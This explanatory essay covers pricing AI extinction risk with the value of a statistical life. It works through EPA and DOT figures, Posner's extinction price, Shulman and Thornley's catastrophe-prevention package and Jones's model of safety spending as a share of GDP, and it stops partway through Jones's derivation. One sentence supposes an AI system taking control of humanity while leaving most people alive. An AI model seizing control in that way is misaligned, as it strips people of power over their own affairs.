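# Pricing AI extinction risk by summing the value of a statistical life over people alive today

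## What is the value of a statistical life?

Some AI researchers think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that kills most people, or everyone. Governments and companies can spend money to make such a catastrophe less likely, and deciding how much to spend raises the question of what a slightly lower risk is worth, counting only the people alive today. Governments already answer similar questions about roads, air pollution and workplace chemicals using the value of a statistical life (VSL), a figure based on how much money people give up to lower their own chance of dying. Philosophers and economists have since applied the VSL to AI risk.

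The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has priced risks this way for decades, and its FAQ page *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. With that reduction, the group can expect one fewer death that year. Together they would pay 100,000 × $100, or $10 million, so the group's VSL is $10 million.

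Nobody in the example pays $10 million, and nobody knows whose death the money will prevent. EPA warns that the figure is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The agency once proposed renaming it "value of mortality risk" and quoting it per one-in-a-million chance of dying, so $10 million per statistical life would become $10 per person for each such chance. The evidence and arithmetic would have stayed the same, and the older name is still used.

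### The derivation for one person

Economists get the same quantity from a small model of one person's choice. Let p be the probability that the person survives the coming period, and w the person's wealth, including future earnings. Let u(w) be the person's utility, or wellbeing, from being alive with that wealth. The model gives death a utility of zero and places no value on money after death, so it leaves out any wish to provide for heirs. The person's expected utility is then

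p·u(w) + (1 − p)·0 = p·u(w).

Since death counts as zero, u(w) measures how much better it is for this person to live with wealth w than to die.

Now offer the person a small increase in the chance of survival, dp, in exchange for a small payment, dw. The extra chance of survival adds u(w)·dp to expected utility. The payment takes away p·u′(w)·dw, where u′(w) is the marginal utility of money: how much one more dollar adds to wellbeing. The factor p appears because the person misses the money only if alive to spend it. The most the person would pay is the sum at which the gain and the loss are equal, u(w)·dp = p·u′(w)·dw. Rearranging gives the payment per unit of survival probability:

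VSL = dw/dp = u(w) / (p·u′(w)).

The numerator, u(w), is the wellbeing at stake, and dividing by the marginal utility of money converts it into dollars. If a person has $5 million in lifetime resources, a survival probability close to 1, and utility equal to the square root of wealth, then u(w)/u′(w) equals 2w and the VSL is about $10 million. That person would pay about $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, as in EPA's example.

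The VSL rises with wealth for two reasons. A richer person has a better life to lose, so u(w), in the numerator, is higher, and misses each dollar less, so u′(w), in the denominator, is lower. The second effect has nothing to do with how good the person's life is, and it accounts for much of the difference in VSL between rich and poor people and countries. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* (Viscusi 2015) reports estimates of the VSL's income elasticity among US workers from 0.5 to over 1.0, meaning that a 10% higher income goes with a VSL from 5% to more than 10% higher. With the square-root function, the elasticity is exactly 1.

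The survival probability has little effect on the VSL when it is near 1. But the VSL doubles for someone with an even chance of surviving, because they have a 50% chance of dying and having no use for the money.

The VSL is a derivative, the rate at which a person would trade money for a change in their risk of death, given their current wealth and risk. Someone with $5 million can have a VSL of $10 million because the rate applies only to small changes in risk. The VSL does not measure the person's worth, to themselves or to anyone else.

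### Paying for safety and accepting danger

There are two ways to ask a person for this rate. Willingness to pay is the most they would give up for a stated reduction in risk, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to bear a stated increase. Spending on AI safety involves willingness to pay, whereas deciding to run some risk to get AI's benefits is closer to willingness to accept.

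For very small changes in risk, the amount a person would pay for a reduction should equal the amount they would want in return for an increase. The person in the square-root example would pay about $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and would want about $100 to accept one, and the two amounts differ by less than a cent. Viscusi reports that labor market evidence supports this. In a study he wrote with two colleagues, workers who moved to riskier jobs and workers who moved to safer ones showed no statistically significant difference in VSL. This is what the theory predicts, though failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that the two are equal.

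Both measures are ex ante valuations, which judge a policy by people's prospects before the outcome is known. An ex post valuation would judge it by the outcome itself. In EPA's example, suppose the group does not buy the protection and one member dies as a result. If the members had known who would die, that person would have paid nearly everything they owned for the protection, and the other 99,999 would have paid nothing. The average payment of $100 makes sense only at the start of the year, when any of them might be the one who dies.

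### Where the numbers come from

Reductions in the risk of death have no direct market price, so economists infer their value from other choices. Most of the evidence comes from wages. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that workers demand extra pay for unpleasant or dangerous jobs. Economists now compare the pay of workers who face different fatality rates, adjust for other features of the jobs, and attribute the remaining difference to the risk. Viscusi put the average value of a statistical life in the US at about $9 million in 2015. At that value, a worker who faces a yearly death risk of 1 in 10,000 earns an extra $900 a year, and one who faces the average job risk at the time, 1 in 25,000, earns an extra $360. Employers occasionally state the premium explicitly. The Philadelphia Zoo, for example, paid its elephant handlers an additional $1,000 a year.

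A pay difference of a few hundred dollars is hard to separate from everything else that makes one job pay better than another. If researchers mismeasure the risk, or miss some other unpleasant feature of dangerous work, the estimate can be badly off. The method also assumes that workers have a fair idea of the risks they run. People who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs. Viscusi reports VSLs far below $9 million among workers in high-risk jobs and of $20 million or more among workers in safer ones, so the average depends on who is in the sample, which excludes children and retired people.

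Consumer choices are another source of evidence. Economists have studied seatbelt use, purchases of smoke detectors, the prices of safer used cars, and the discount on houses near environmental hazards. These studies include people outside the workforce, but the choices are hard to interpret. Buying a smoke detector shows only that the buyer valued the protection at no less than its price. Somebody who chooses a small car may be accepting a higher risk of death, or may want to spend less on fuel.

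Surveys avoid these problems by asking people directly what they would pay to reduce a risk. They can cover any risk to any group, including risks that have no market price. But respondents do not actually pay, and many people struggle with very small probabilities. Someone who offers $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 may offer about the same to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000. The first answer implies a VSL of $10 million and the second about $1 million.

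Published estimates may also be biased because researchers submit, and journals accept, the ones that look plausible. Viscusi found statistically significant bias of this kind, but his corrected estimates stayed close to the values that US agencies were using.

A VSL estimated for one kind of risk may also not suit another. EPA's *Appendix B* (2024), part of the agency's guidelines for economic analysis, lists eight features that affect how people perceive a risk, among them whether it is voluntary or involuntary, ordinary or catastrophic, old or new, and controllable or not. Accidents at work are familiar, and workers take on the risk more or less by choice. For almost everyone, the risk from AI would be involuntary, catastrophic, new and uncontrollable. EPA notes that studies generally find that voluntariness and control affect the value people place on safety, but without consensus on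 the direction or size of the effect. Official VSLs come mainly from job risks, and it isn't clear whether a calculation about AI should adjust them up or down.

### The figures governments use

In 1982 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration still valued preventing a death at the victim's lost earnings and medical costs. By that measure, the costs of its proposed rule on hazardous chemicals exceeded the benefits, and the White House budget office rejected it. The government asked Viscusi to settle the dispute, and he used a VSL of $3 million, roughly ten times the earlier figure. The benefits then exceeded the costs, and the Reagan administration approved the rule. Other agencies later adopted the VSL too, and Viscusi suspects that the larger benefit estimates were part of the appeal.

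The Department of Transportation (DOT) probably has the highest figure in routine use at a large agency today. DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The increase reflects the department's adjustments for growth in prices and real incomes, using a method it adopted in 2013, rather than new findings about how people value safety.

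EPA's central estimate is $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, compared with DOT's $12.5 million for the same year. EPA obtains its figure by fitting a statistical distribution to 26 estimates, 21 from labor markets and five from surveys, which range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. The standard deviation is $7.2 million. The underlying studies were published between 1974 and 1991, and EPA acknowledges that they may contain considerable measurement error and reflect outdated preferences. It still uses the figure because its scientific advisers endorsed the approach and it has not finished a replacement. The official figure is therefore a convention, and the evidence varies so widely that an analyst who uses $10 million to price AI extinction risk could also defend $5 million or $20 million.

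According to Viscusi, the British government relies mainly on surveys, particularly about transport safety, because wage studies there have given unstable results. British guidance also doubled the value for cancer deaths without citing evidence for the size of the premium. At the time, the EPA had provisionally added 50%. Viscusi's work with colleagues supported a premium of about 21%. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reduction Benefits of Federal Regulations* (2025) proposes that U.S. agencies use labor-market and survey studies together.

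Within a country, agencies generally apply one VSL to everyone. Attempts to vary it by age have failed. In 2003 EPA tried a value 37% lower for people over 65 and dropped it after a public outcry. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance under which its analysts would test the effect of doubling the value for people under 18, to $26 million. The commission withdrew that guidance on February 24, 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it objected that the doubling rested on four surveys of unrepresentative groups, such as parents in Milan and in Orlando, Florida. It also cited a 2025 executive order that it said now requires it to follow the budget office's guidance.

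A single value per life treats the deaths of a child and an 80-year-old as equal losses, though the child loses far more years. To account for this, some economists use the value of a statistical life year instead. A new paper by Viscusi estimates it at $600,000 to $800,000, using fatality rates by industry and occupation and a 3% interest rate (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*, 2026). At $700,000 a year, discounted at 3%, forty remaining years are worth about $16 million and ten about $6 million. The EPA does not recommend valuing lives by the year, saying that empirical studies contradict some of the method's assumptions.

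The largest recent change in federal practice concerns when agencies use the VSL. In January 2026, in its economic analysis of a rule on combustion turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone until it had enough confidence in its models. It argued that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) reports that in 2024 the agency expected a tighter limit on fine particles to bring net benefits of $22 billion to $46 billion in 2032, with compliance costs of $590 million.

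Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains why critics' accusation that EPA valued human life at zero is wrong as a matter of law. The duty to compare costs with benefits in money comes from executive orders, and EPA did not set the turbine limits by giving lives a value of zero. The economic objection is harder to answer. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, point out that EPA had published uncertainty ranges for decades and still puts a dollar figure on compliance costs, which are also uncertain.

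EPA has not changed its central VSL. It lists the valuation of deaths among its uncertainties, but most of its criticism concerns an earlier step, the estimate of how many deaths a ton of air pollution causes. That estimate draws on decades of epidemiology. Pricing a reduction in AI risk requires a similar estimate of how much a given policy lowers the probability of catastrophe, but there is no record of past catastrophes to base it on.

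## How is it multiplied across a population to price a catastrophe?

A highway department that expects a new barrier to save ten lives multiplies ten by the VSL and compares the result with the cost. Pricing a catastrophe takes the same multiplication, except that the number of lives is an expectation: the fall in the probability of the catastrophe times the number of people it would kill. The benefit of lowering the risk is

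ΔP × f × N × VSL / (1 + r)^t.

Here ΔP is the fall in probability, N is the population, and f is the fraction of the population that the catastrophe would kill. The divisor applies a yearly discount rate r to a benefit that arrives t years from now. Suppose a policy lowers by one in a million the risk that everyone in a country of 330 million dies. It saves 330 expected lives, which at $10 million each are worth $3.3 billion before discounting.

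### Posner's price for extinction

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, made an early attempt at this in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He priced human extinction at $600 trillion, according to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book. He valued the six billion people then alive at $50,000 each, which came to $300 trillion, and doubled that to allow for future lives. Posner used the doubled figure for two risks, a 10-kilometer asteroid and a particle collider accident that turns the Earth into a small, dense ball of "strange matter". He also considered superintelligent machines, but set them aside because he thought they would become a real threat only after decades of scientific advance.

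Posner accepted wage studies that put the VSL at several million dollars, but he cut the value a hundredfold, to $50,000, for probabilities of death below one in a million. He gave three reasons. Studies of risky choices do not cover risks that small. People tend to ignore very small risks. And since willingness to pay stops being proportional to risk when risks are large, it might do the same when they are tiny.

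Parson found none of this persuasive. At $5 million per life, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk is worth $5, which is too little to detect in wages, so the missing evidence does not favor a lower value. People often overestimate small risks that are unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded. Standard models of utility depart from proportionality at high risks, but they give a constant VSL for risks below about 1 in 1,000.

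The square-root example from the previous section supports Parson. A person with $5 million would pay $3.75 million to remove a one-in-two risk of death, or $7.5 million per unit of risk. For a risk of 1 in 1,000 the rate is $9.995 million, and for one in a million it is almost exactly $10 million. Posner's rule also makes the price depend on how the risk is divided. At $5 million per life, removing a risk of 1 in 100,000 is worth $50 to each person. If a government removes the same risk in a hundred equal steps, each step falls below Posner's threshold and is worth half a cent, for a total of 50 cents.

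The rule led Posner to some odd totals. He judged a 2-kilometer asteroid strike that would kill 1.5 billion people likely enough that he did not reduce the value per life. At $2 million per life, the cost was $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for human extinction. In a talk that Reason reported, he valued 100 million American deaths in a bioterrorist attack at $7 million each, for a total of $1 quadrillion after adding an allowance for pain and suffering.

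Johnson (2009) raised another objection in *The Black Hole Case*, a law article about attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider for fear it would create a black hole. Johnson argued that the value of a life does not vary with the probability of losing it. A person killed by a contaminated peach is just as dead whether the odds of contamination were one in a billion or one in three. In Johnson's view, people who demand less per unit of risk when a risk is tiny are being irrational, and cost-benefit analysis should not copy their mistake. Johnson restored the $5 million figure and got $30 quadrillion for the six billion people then alive.

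I think his conclusion is right and his reason only partly right.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) changes when risks are large, as the one-in-two example shows. "Dead is dead" is a judgment about the outcome after the fact, but the VSL measures how people value a risk beforehand. Johnson's figure is still right because the VSL stops changing once risks are small.

Johnson also showed how fragile such sums can be. Posner had credited an American collider with $2.1 billion in research benefits, then subtracted $1.7 billion in costs and $500 million for a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth over ten years. That left a loss of $100 million. Posner admitted that his figure of $250 million a year for research benefits was arbitrary, so Johnson substituted an equally arbitrary $350 million, lowered the value per life to $35,000, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. With $5 million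 per life, the expected loss is about $30 billion before discounting, too much for any plausible change in the research benefits to offset. But the European laboratory CERN had put the probability at no more than 1 in 500 million per year, which brings the expected loss down to $600 million. Once the value per life is settled, the answer depends mostly on the probability.

Posner had no estimate of how much spending would reduce a risk. He divided yearly spending by the cost of the disaster and treated the result as the probability implied by the spending. By his account, about $4 million a year went on asteroid risks, which implied a yearly probability of about 1 in 800 million for a 2-kilometer asteroid. The actual estimate was 1 in 250,000, so he concluded that spending was too low. Parson objected that this compares totals, when the right amount to spend depends on how much the next dollar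 lowers the risk. If nothing can lower a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however terrible the outcome. If spending E lowers the probability P along the curve P = kE^(−a), the best ratio of spending to loss is aP, so Posner's rule is correct only when a equals 1.

According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) found that halving the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike this century would be worth far more than it would cost. But Matheny counted future people and thought it unnecessary to discount their lives, so his total does not measure the loss to people alive today.

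### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley argue against that mixture. They say that governments that counted future generations when valuing a policy, then applied a spending threshold from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, would spend more than most citizens would accept. Their own calculation uses the US government's standard methods and does not depend on giving future generations any value.

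Shulman and Thornley start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that the next hundred years carry a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or otherwise. They assume that each of these events would be a global catastrophe, killing at least 5 billion people. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. A constant risk of about 1.85% per decade gives the same 17% over a century.

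The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so a global catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people. If Americans are as exposed as everyone else, each has at least a 1.03% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade. Allowing for the 6% or so who will die of something else first, the average risk is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

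That 1% does not enter the price. The price depends on how far a policy lowers the risk, and Shulman and Thornley propose a package that they expect to lower it by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. They put the cost at under $400 billion. The items they list come to $319.6 billion:

- $176.4 billion for federal pandemic preparedness
- $122.4 billion for a network that would monitor wastewater for new pathogens
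- $0.8 billion for the Biological Weapons Convention
- up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risk
- up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance

Cutting the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 expected lives. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets all the benefits at the end of the decade. Discounting the benefit over ten years at 7% divides it by 1.97, leaving $646 billion, about 1.6 times the cost.

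Some of that benefit goes to children born during the decade. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people already alive in 2025. 80% of $646 billion is $517 billion, which is still more than the cost. The 80% figure probably understates the share of the benefit going to people alive in 2025, because the VSL counts each death equally. The people excluded are mostly small children with many years ahead of them, so they make up a smaller share of the deaths than of the life-years.

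These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the effect, and they prefer the department's central VSL for 2021, $11.8 million, and a discount rate of 3%. With those inputs, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, over 20 times the cost. Of the roughly twelvefold increase, a factor of about 1.5 comes from the lower discount rate, about 1.7 from the higher VSL, and 5 from the larger effect, which is the input with the least evidence behind it.

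### What AI safety alone would have to achieve

AI accounts for about 3% of the listed cost, so the result for the package says little about whether the AI part is worth funding. But the same figures give a break-even point. If a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion buys its money's worth with a cut of

0.1 × 10 / 646 ≈ 0.0015 percentage points,

or about 1 chance in 65,000 over the decade. If only the benefits to people alive today count, the figure rises to 0.0019 points. With the preferred VSL and discount rate it falls to about 0.0006.

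All of these assume that a catastrophe kills only five people in nine. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, a cut of about 0.0009 points is enough with the cautious inputs.

Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century works out to about 1.05% per decade. To break even, AI safety work would have to lower that ten-year risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about one part in 700. That is a small share of the risk, but the share would be larger if the starting risk were lower.

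### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Ord's 10% is the product of two guesses, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, put the risk above 10% by 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley cite all three estimates and say their own is close to Ord's. They also warn that small changes in wording produced implausibly different answers in an earlier survey of such researchers.

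Other forecasters have given much lower numbers. In 2022 the organization that became the Forecasting Research Institute ran the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with over 200 participants. Some were experts on the risks and others were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The online post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* lists their forecasts for AI. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

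| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The post applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the superforecasters' numbers, with a VSL of $7 million and a 3% discount rate. It values cutting the existing risk by 1%, which is a much smaller change than one percentage point. For AI extinction by 2050, such a cut is worth $3.4 billion to the United States. On these numbers, $10 billion of AI safety spending is easy to justify, because it would have to remove only about 3% of the risk. For extinction by 2030, the same cut is worth only $0.02 billion,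 so even removing the whole risk would be worth about $2 billion, less than the program's cost.

Forecasters made all of these AI estimates in 2022 or earlier, and AI has advanced a lot since. More recent writing on the economics of extinction still relies on them. In his May 2026 lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury), the Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh quoted Ord's figure of a 1 in 6 risk from all causes over the coming century. If human-level AI is closer than Ord assumed in 2020, more of the risk falls in the next decade than an even spread over a century implies. Shulman and Thornley also mention the opposite possibility, that the most dangerous period is more than ten years away.

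These probabilities also include outcomes that the VSL can't price. Leigh presents Ord's 1 in 6 as the odds of extinction, but it covers any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, and the 2022 survey asked about disempowerment as well as extinction. An AI system might take control but leave most people alive. That could be terrible, but the VSL puts a price only on deaths. If half of Ord's 10% consisted of such outcomes, only 5% would belong in the calculation.

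### Can spending lower the risk by that much?

Shulman and Thornley offer little evidence that their package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match everything known about ours and differ in what is unknown, and they claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This clarifies what a 0.1-point reduction means but doesn't show that it is achievable. The reduction would remove about 5% of the 1.85% risk they start from. By contrast, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2030 at 0.01%, although Shulman and Thornley's threshold of 5 billion deaths includes many disasters short of extinction.

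In comments on the chapter's online version, *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Ord objected that cost-benefit analysts usually frown on letting speculative estimates drive a large funding decision. Thornley agreed that speculation was a major problem, but replied that an unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That is a fair answer if the estimate is unbiased, but people tend to propose the programs whose effects they rate most highly, and those are the ones they are most likely to have overrated. Shulman and Thornley describe the same effect among AI developers, where those who most underestimate the dangers are the most likely to deploy a risky system.

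For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley have a second argument that doesn't depend on such guesses. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics of that size have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly risk of one by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic part of the package costs. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes, so the case for the AI spending depends entirely on judgment.

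Ord's other objection was that, on the cautious inputs, a government following cost-benefit analysis would fund a smaller package. The package's total benefits barely exceed its costs on those inputs, and some of the spending must be more effective than the rest, so the least effective spending would cost more than it returns. The policies also overlap. In Shulman and Thornley's own example, safer biological research and a pathogen monitoring network would each cut a 1% risk by half a percentage point if adopted alone, but whichever is adopted second would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

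Thornley replied that each part of the package would plausibly pass on more reasonable inputs, and he wrote a new paragraph for the chapter to emphasize those inputs. This helps, but it makes the argument depend again on the estimate of 0.5 points. For AI, the first money spent probably does the most good, because so little has been spent so far. Shulman and Thornley put total spending on AI catastrophe risk at under $100 million a year, and their $10 billion over a decade would be at least ten times that annual rate. Working out how much to spend in total would require a model of how risk responds to spending, which the economist Charles Jones has built.

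### The value per life and the discount rate

The choice of VSL matters less. The Department of Transportation's current figure of $14.2 million is about twice the $7 million in the cautious calculation and would raise the benefit from $646 billion to about $1.3 trillion. Shulman and Thornley also tried a much lower valuation of $100,000 per year of healthy life, which they derive from a $50,000 threshold that American researchers often cite for medical spending. At $100,000, a 0.1-point cut in risk is worth at least $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000, the benefit would be about half that, and the package would have to reduce risk further for its benefit to exceed its cost.

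Agencies discount future benefits because money spent now could earn a return elsewhere and because people prefer benefits sooner. Over ten years, a 3% discount rate gives a result about 1.5 times as large as a 7% rate. Assuming that every benefit arrives at the end of the decade also lowers the estimate. If the risk fell evenly over the ten years, the cautious estimate of the benefit at 7% would be about $900 billion.

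Discounting matters far more for distant risks. At a 3% discount rate, a death prevented 75 years from now counts for about a ninth as much as one prevented today, and at 7% it counts for 1/160 as much. But few people alive today will still be alive then, so a calculation restricted to their lives would give late catastrophes little weight even without discounting.

### Counting one country's lives

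A US agency that counts only American deaths leaves out about 96% of the people a global catastrophe would threaten. The spending protects them too, so the calculation understates the benefit to the world. Counting only domestic deaths also makes the result depend on which country does the calculation. Ord pointed out that the United Kingdom has about a fifth as many people as the United States and uses a VSL about a fifth as high, so the same reduction in risk is worth about 1/25 as much there. The preferred estimate of $8.05 trillion would fall to about $320 billion, and the package would fail the cost-benefit test.

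The case for funding only the AI part is stronger. With the same British figures and a 3% discount rate, $10 billion of AI safety work pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.016 percentage points, which is only 1.5% of the AI risk per decade that Ord's estimate implies. So if Ord's estimate is roughly right, even a middle-sized country could justify funding the whole program on its own.

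For the more expensive items, Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost. A policy that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States on the cautious inputs, but a coalition could afford it. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when every party would gain, and that relying on them weakens the case. Thornley countered with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. American cost-benefit analysis showed that cutting those chemicals was worthwhile even if the United States acted alone, and more so if others joined.

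*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* instead applies the American $7 million to every life in the world, which raises the value of removing 1% of the AI extinction risk by 2050 from $3.4 billion to $89.1 billion. No government values foreign lives this way in general, though the US has counted harm to foreigners in its estimates of the cost of carbon emissions. A reader of the post argued that because a malaria charity can save a life for around $5,000, someone who cares equally about everyone should require AI safety spending to save lives for far less than $7 million each.

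### Would voters accept the policy?

Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund every policy against global catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test. They claim this would be "democratically acceptable", meaning that a democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place. Cost-benefit analysis is based on what citizens themselves would be willing to pay, so they would rarely have to pay much more than the protection is worth to them. Shulman and Thornley contrast this with a policy that treats the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss, which could justify heavy taxes and deep cuts to other public services for tiny reductions in risk. They expect their own policy to achieve nearly as much safety, because the best measures are cheap enough to pass the test and further spending brings steeply diminishing returns.

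The full package would cost each American about $1,200 over ten years and, on the cautious inputs, give each a reduction in risk worth about $1,960 after discounting. The AI part would cost each person about $30, or $3 a year. These are averages, so some taxpayers could lose even if total benefits exceed total costs. The Kaldor–Hicks test allows for this, since it requires only that those who gain could compensate those who lose. Shulman and Thornley would also count what citizens are willing to pay to benefit others, including future generations.

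They argue that the policy is feasible because American agencies already use cost-benefit analysis routinely. That argument is somewhat weaker now that EPA has stopped pricing the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. An agency that finds estimates based on decades of epidemiology too uncertain is unlikely to accept one based on imagined worlds.

Ord doubted that the method would persuade anyone outside the civil service, since many voters and politicians find it boring or even repellent. Thornley answered that the test should decide which policies to fund, and that advocates can argue for those policies in whatever terms work. Ord also objected to calling policies that go further than the test supports "unacceptable". He argued that elected leaders may act on moral grounds before the public agrees with them, and that governments often adopt small safety measures that fail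 a cost-benefit test without anyone calling them undemocratic. Thornley conceded the point about small measures. He reserved the word for policies that cost more than citizens would pay by both a large factor and a large absolute amount.

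## How does Jones's model turn it into a share of national income?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much a society should spend in total to make AI less likely to kill everyone, and gives the answer as a share of GDP. Shulman and Thornley asked only whether one package of policies was worth its cost. In simplified form, Jones's argument is that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. American GDP per person is about $85,000 a year, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's income to avoid that risk.

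Because the $100,000 is a single sum and income is annual, Jones spreads the payment over the years before the danger arrives. This gives about 5% of GDP a year for two decades, or 10% or more a year for one decade. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the money removes the whole risk. Most of the paper is about how much to spend when money removes only part of it.

Jones circulated the paper in March 2025 and later published it as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*. The chapter's abstract extends the period of danger from the working paper's "the next decade" to "the next decade or two". His main conclusion in both versions is that, in most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

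### The comparison with Covid

Jones says the question first seemed too open-ended for standard economics, but the Covid-19 pandemic suggested an approach. The disease killed about 1.3 million Americans, a mortality rate he puts at roughly 0.3%. People cut back on work, travel and shopping to avoid it, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 0.3% risk is worth $30,000 per person, or about a third of a year's GDP. In a 2020 paper, Jones and two colleagues estimated that Americans would have given up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of them.

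Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison. He points out that the pandemic was short, whereas he proposes spending for a decade, and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. The comparison is also imperfect because the 0.3% is the share of people who died despite the precautions, so it does not measure how much risk the lost GDP removed. People who stayed at home in 2020 protected themselves as well as others, whereas someone who pays for AI safety gets the same protection as a neighbor who pays nothing, so everyone has a reason to let others pay.

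### The model

Jones models a representative agent, one average person who stands in for the whole population and so hides any differences between rich and poor. Time comes in periods of T years, with T usually set to ten. In the first period the agent has income y and divides it between consumption, c, and spending on AI safety, x. At the end of the period, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If the agent survives, the rest of life brings utility V, which the agent discounts by a factor β because it comes later. The agent chooses x to maximize

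u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V, where c + x = y.

Income does not depend on x. In this model, safety work costs money but never slows AI down or makes it less useful.

Another dollar spent on safety costs the agent u′(c), the marginal utility of money. It also lowers the probability of extinction by −δ′(x), and each unit of survival probability is worth βV. At the best level of spending, the cost and the benefit of the last dollar are equal:

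u′(c) = −δ′(x)·β·V.

This is the same trade that defines the VSL, which here is V/u′(c). Jones sets it at $10 million.

To get a share of income, multiply both sides by x and divide them by u′(c)·c. Let s be the share x/y, and let η be the elasticity of risk with respect to spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)·c).

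The three factors on the right are the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk, and the value of life as a multiple of consumption. Jones tries an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. Consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, so a $10 million value of life is about 180 years of consumption. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and Jones concludes that it could be optimal to spend at least that share of GDP.

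Jones means all three inputs to be low. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. He has no data for the effectiveness of 0.01 and says only that it seems plausible.

### The baseline answer

To solve the model fully, Jones needs a curve that links spending to risk. He uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αx).

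Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the fraction of that risk that money could remove. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Jones sets α using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent its entire GDP on safety for one year. He sets ξ at one half, so each further year's worth of GDP removes half of the remaining removable risk. Since x is measured as a share of ten years' GDP, α equals −10 × ln(0.5), or 6.93.

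Jones sets relative risk aversion at 2, which means that marginal utility quadruples when consumption halves. He also lowers the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million, because a 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the risk arrives ten years later. Discounting at about 1% a year brings the value to about 122 years of consumption.

Jones first gives an approximate solution:

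s ≈ φ·δ₀·(value of life) − 1/(ξT).

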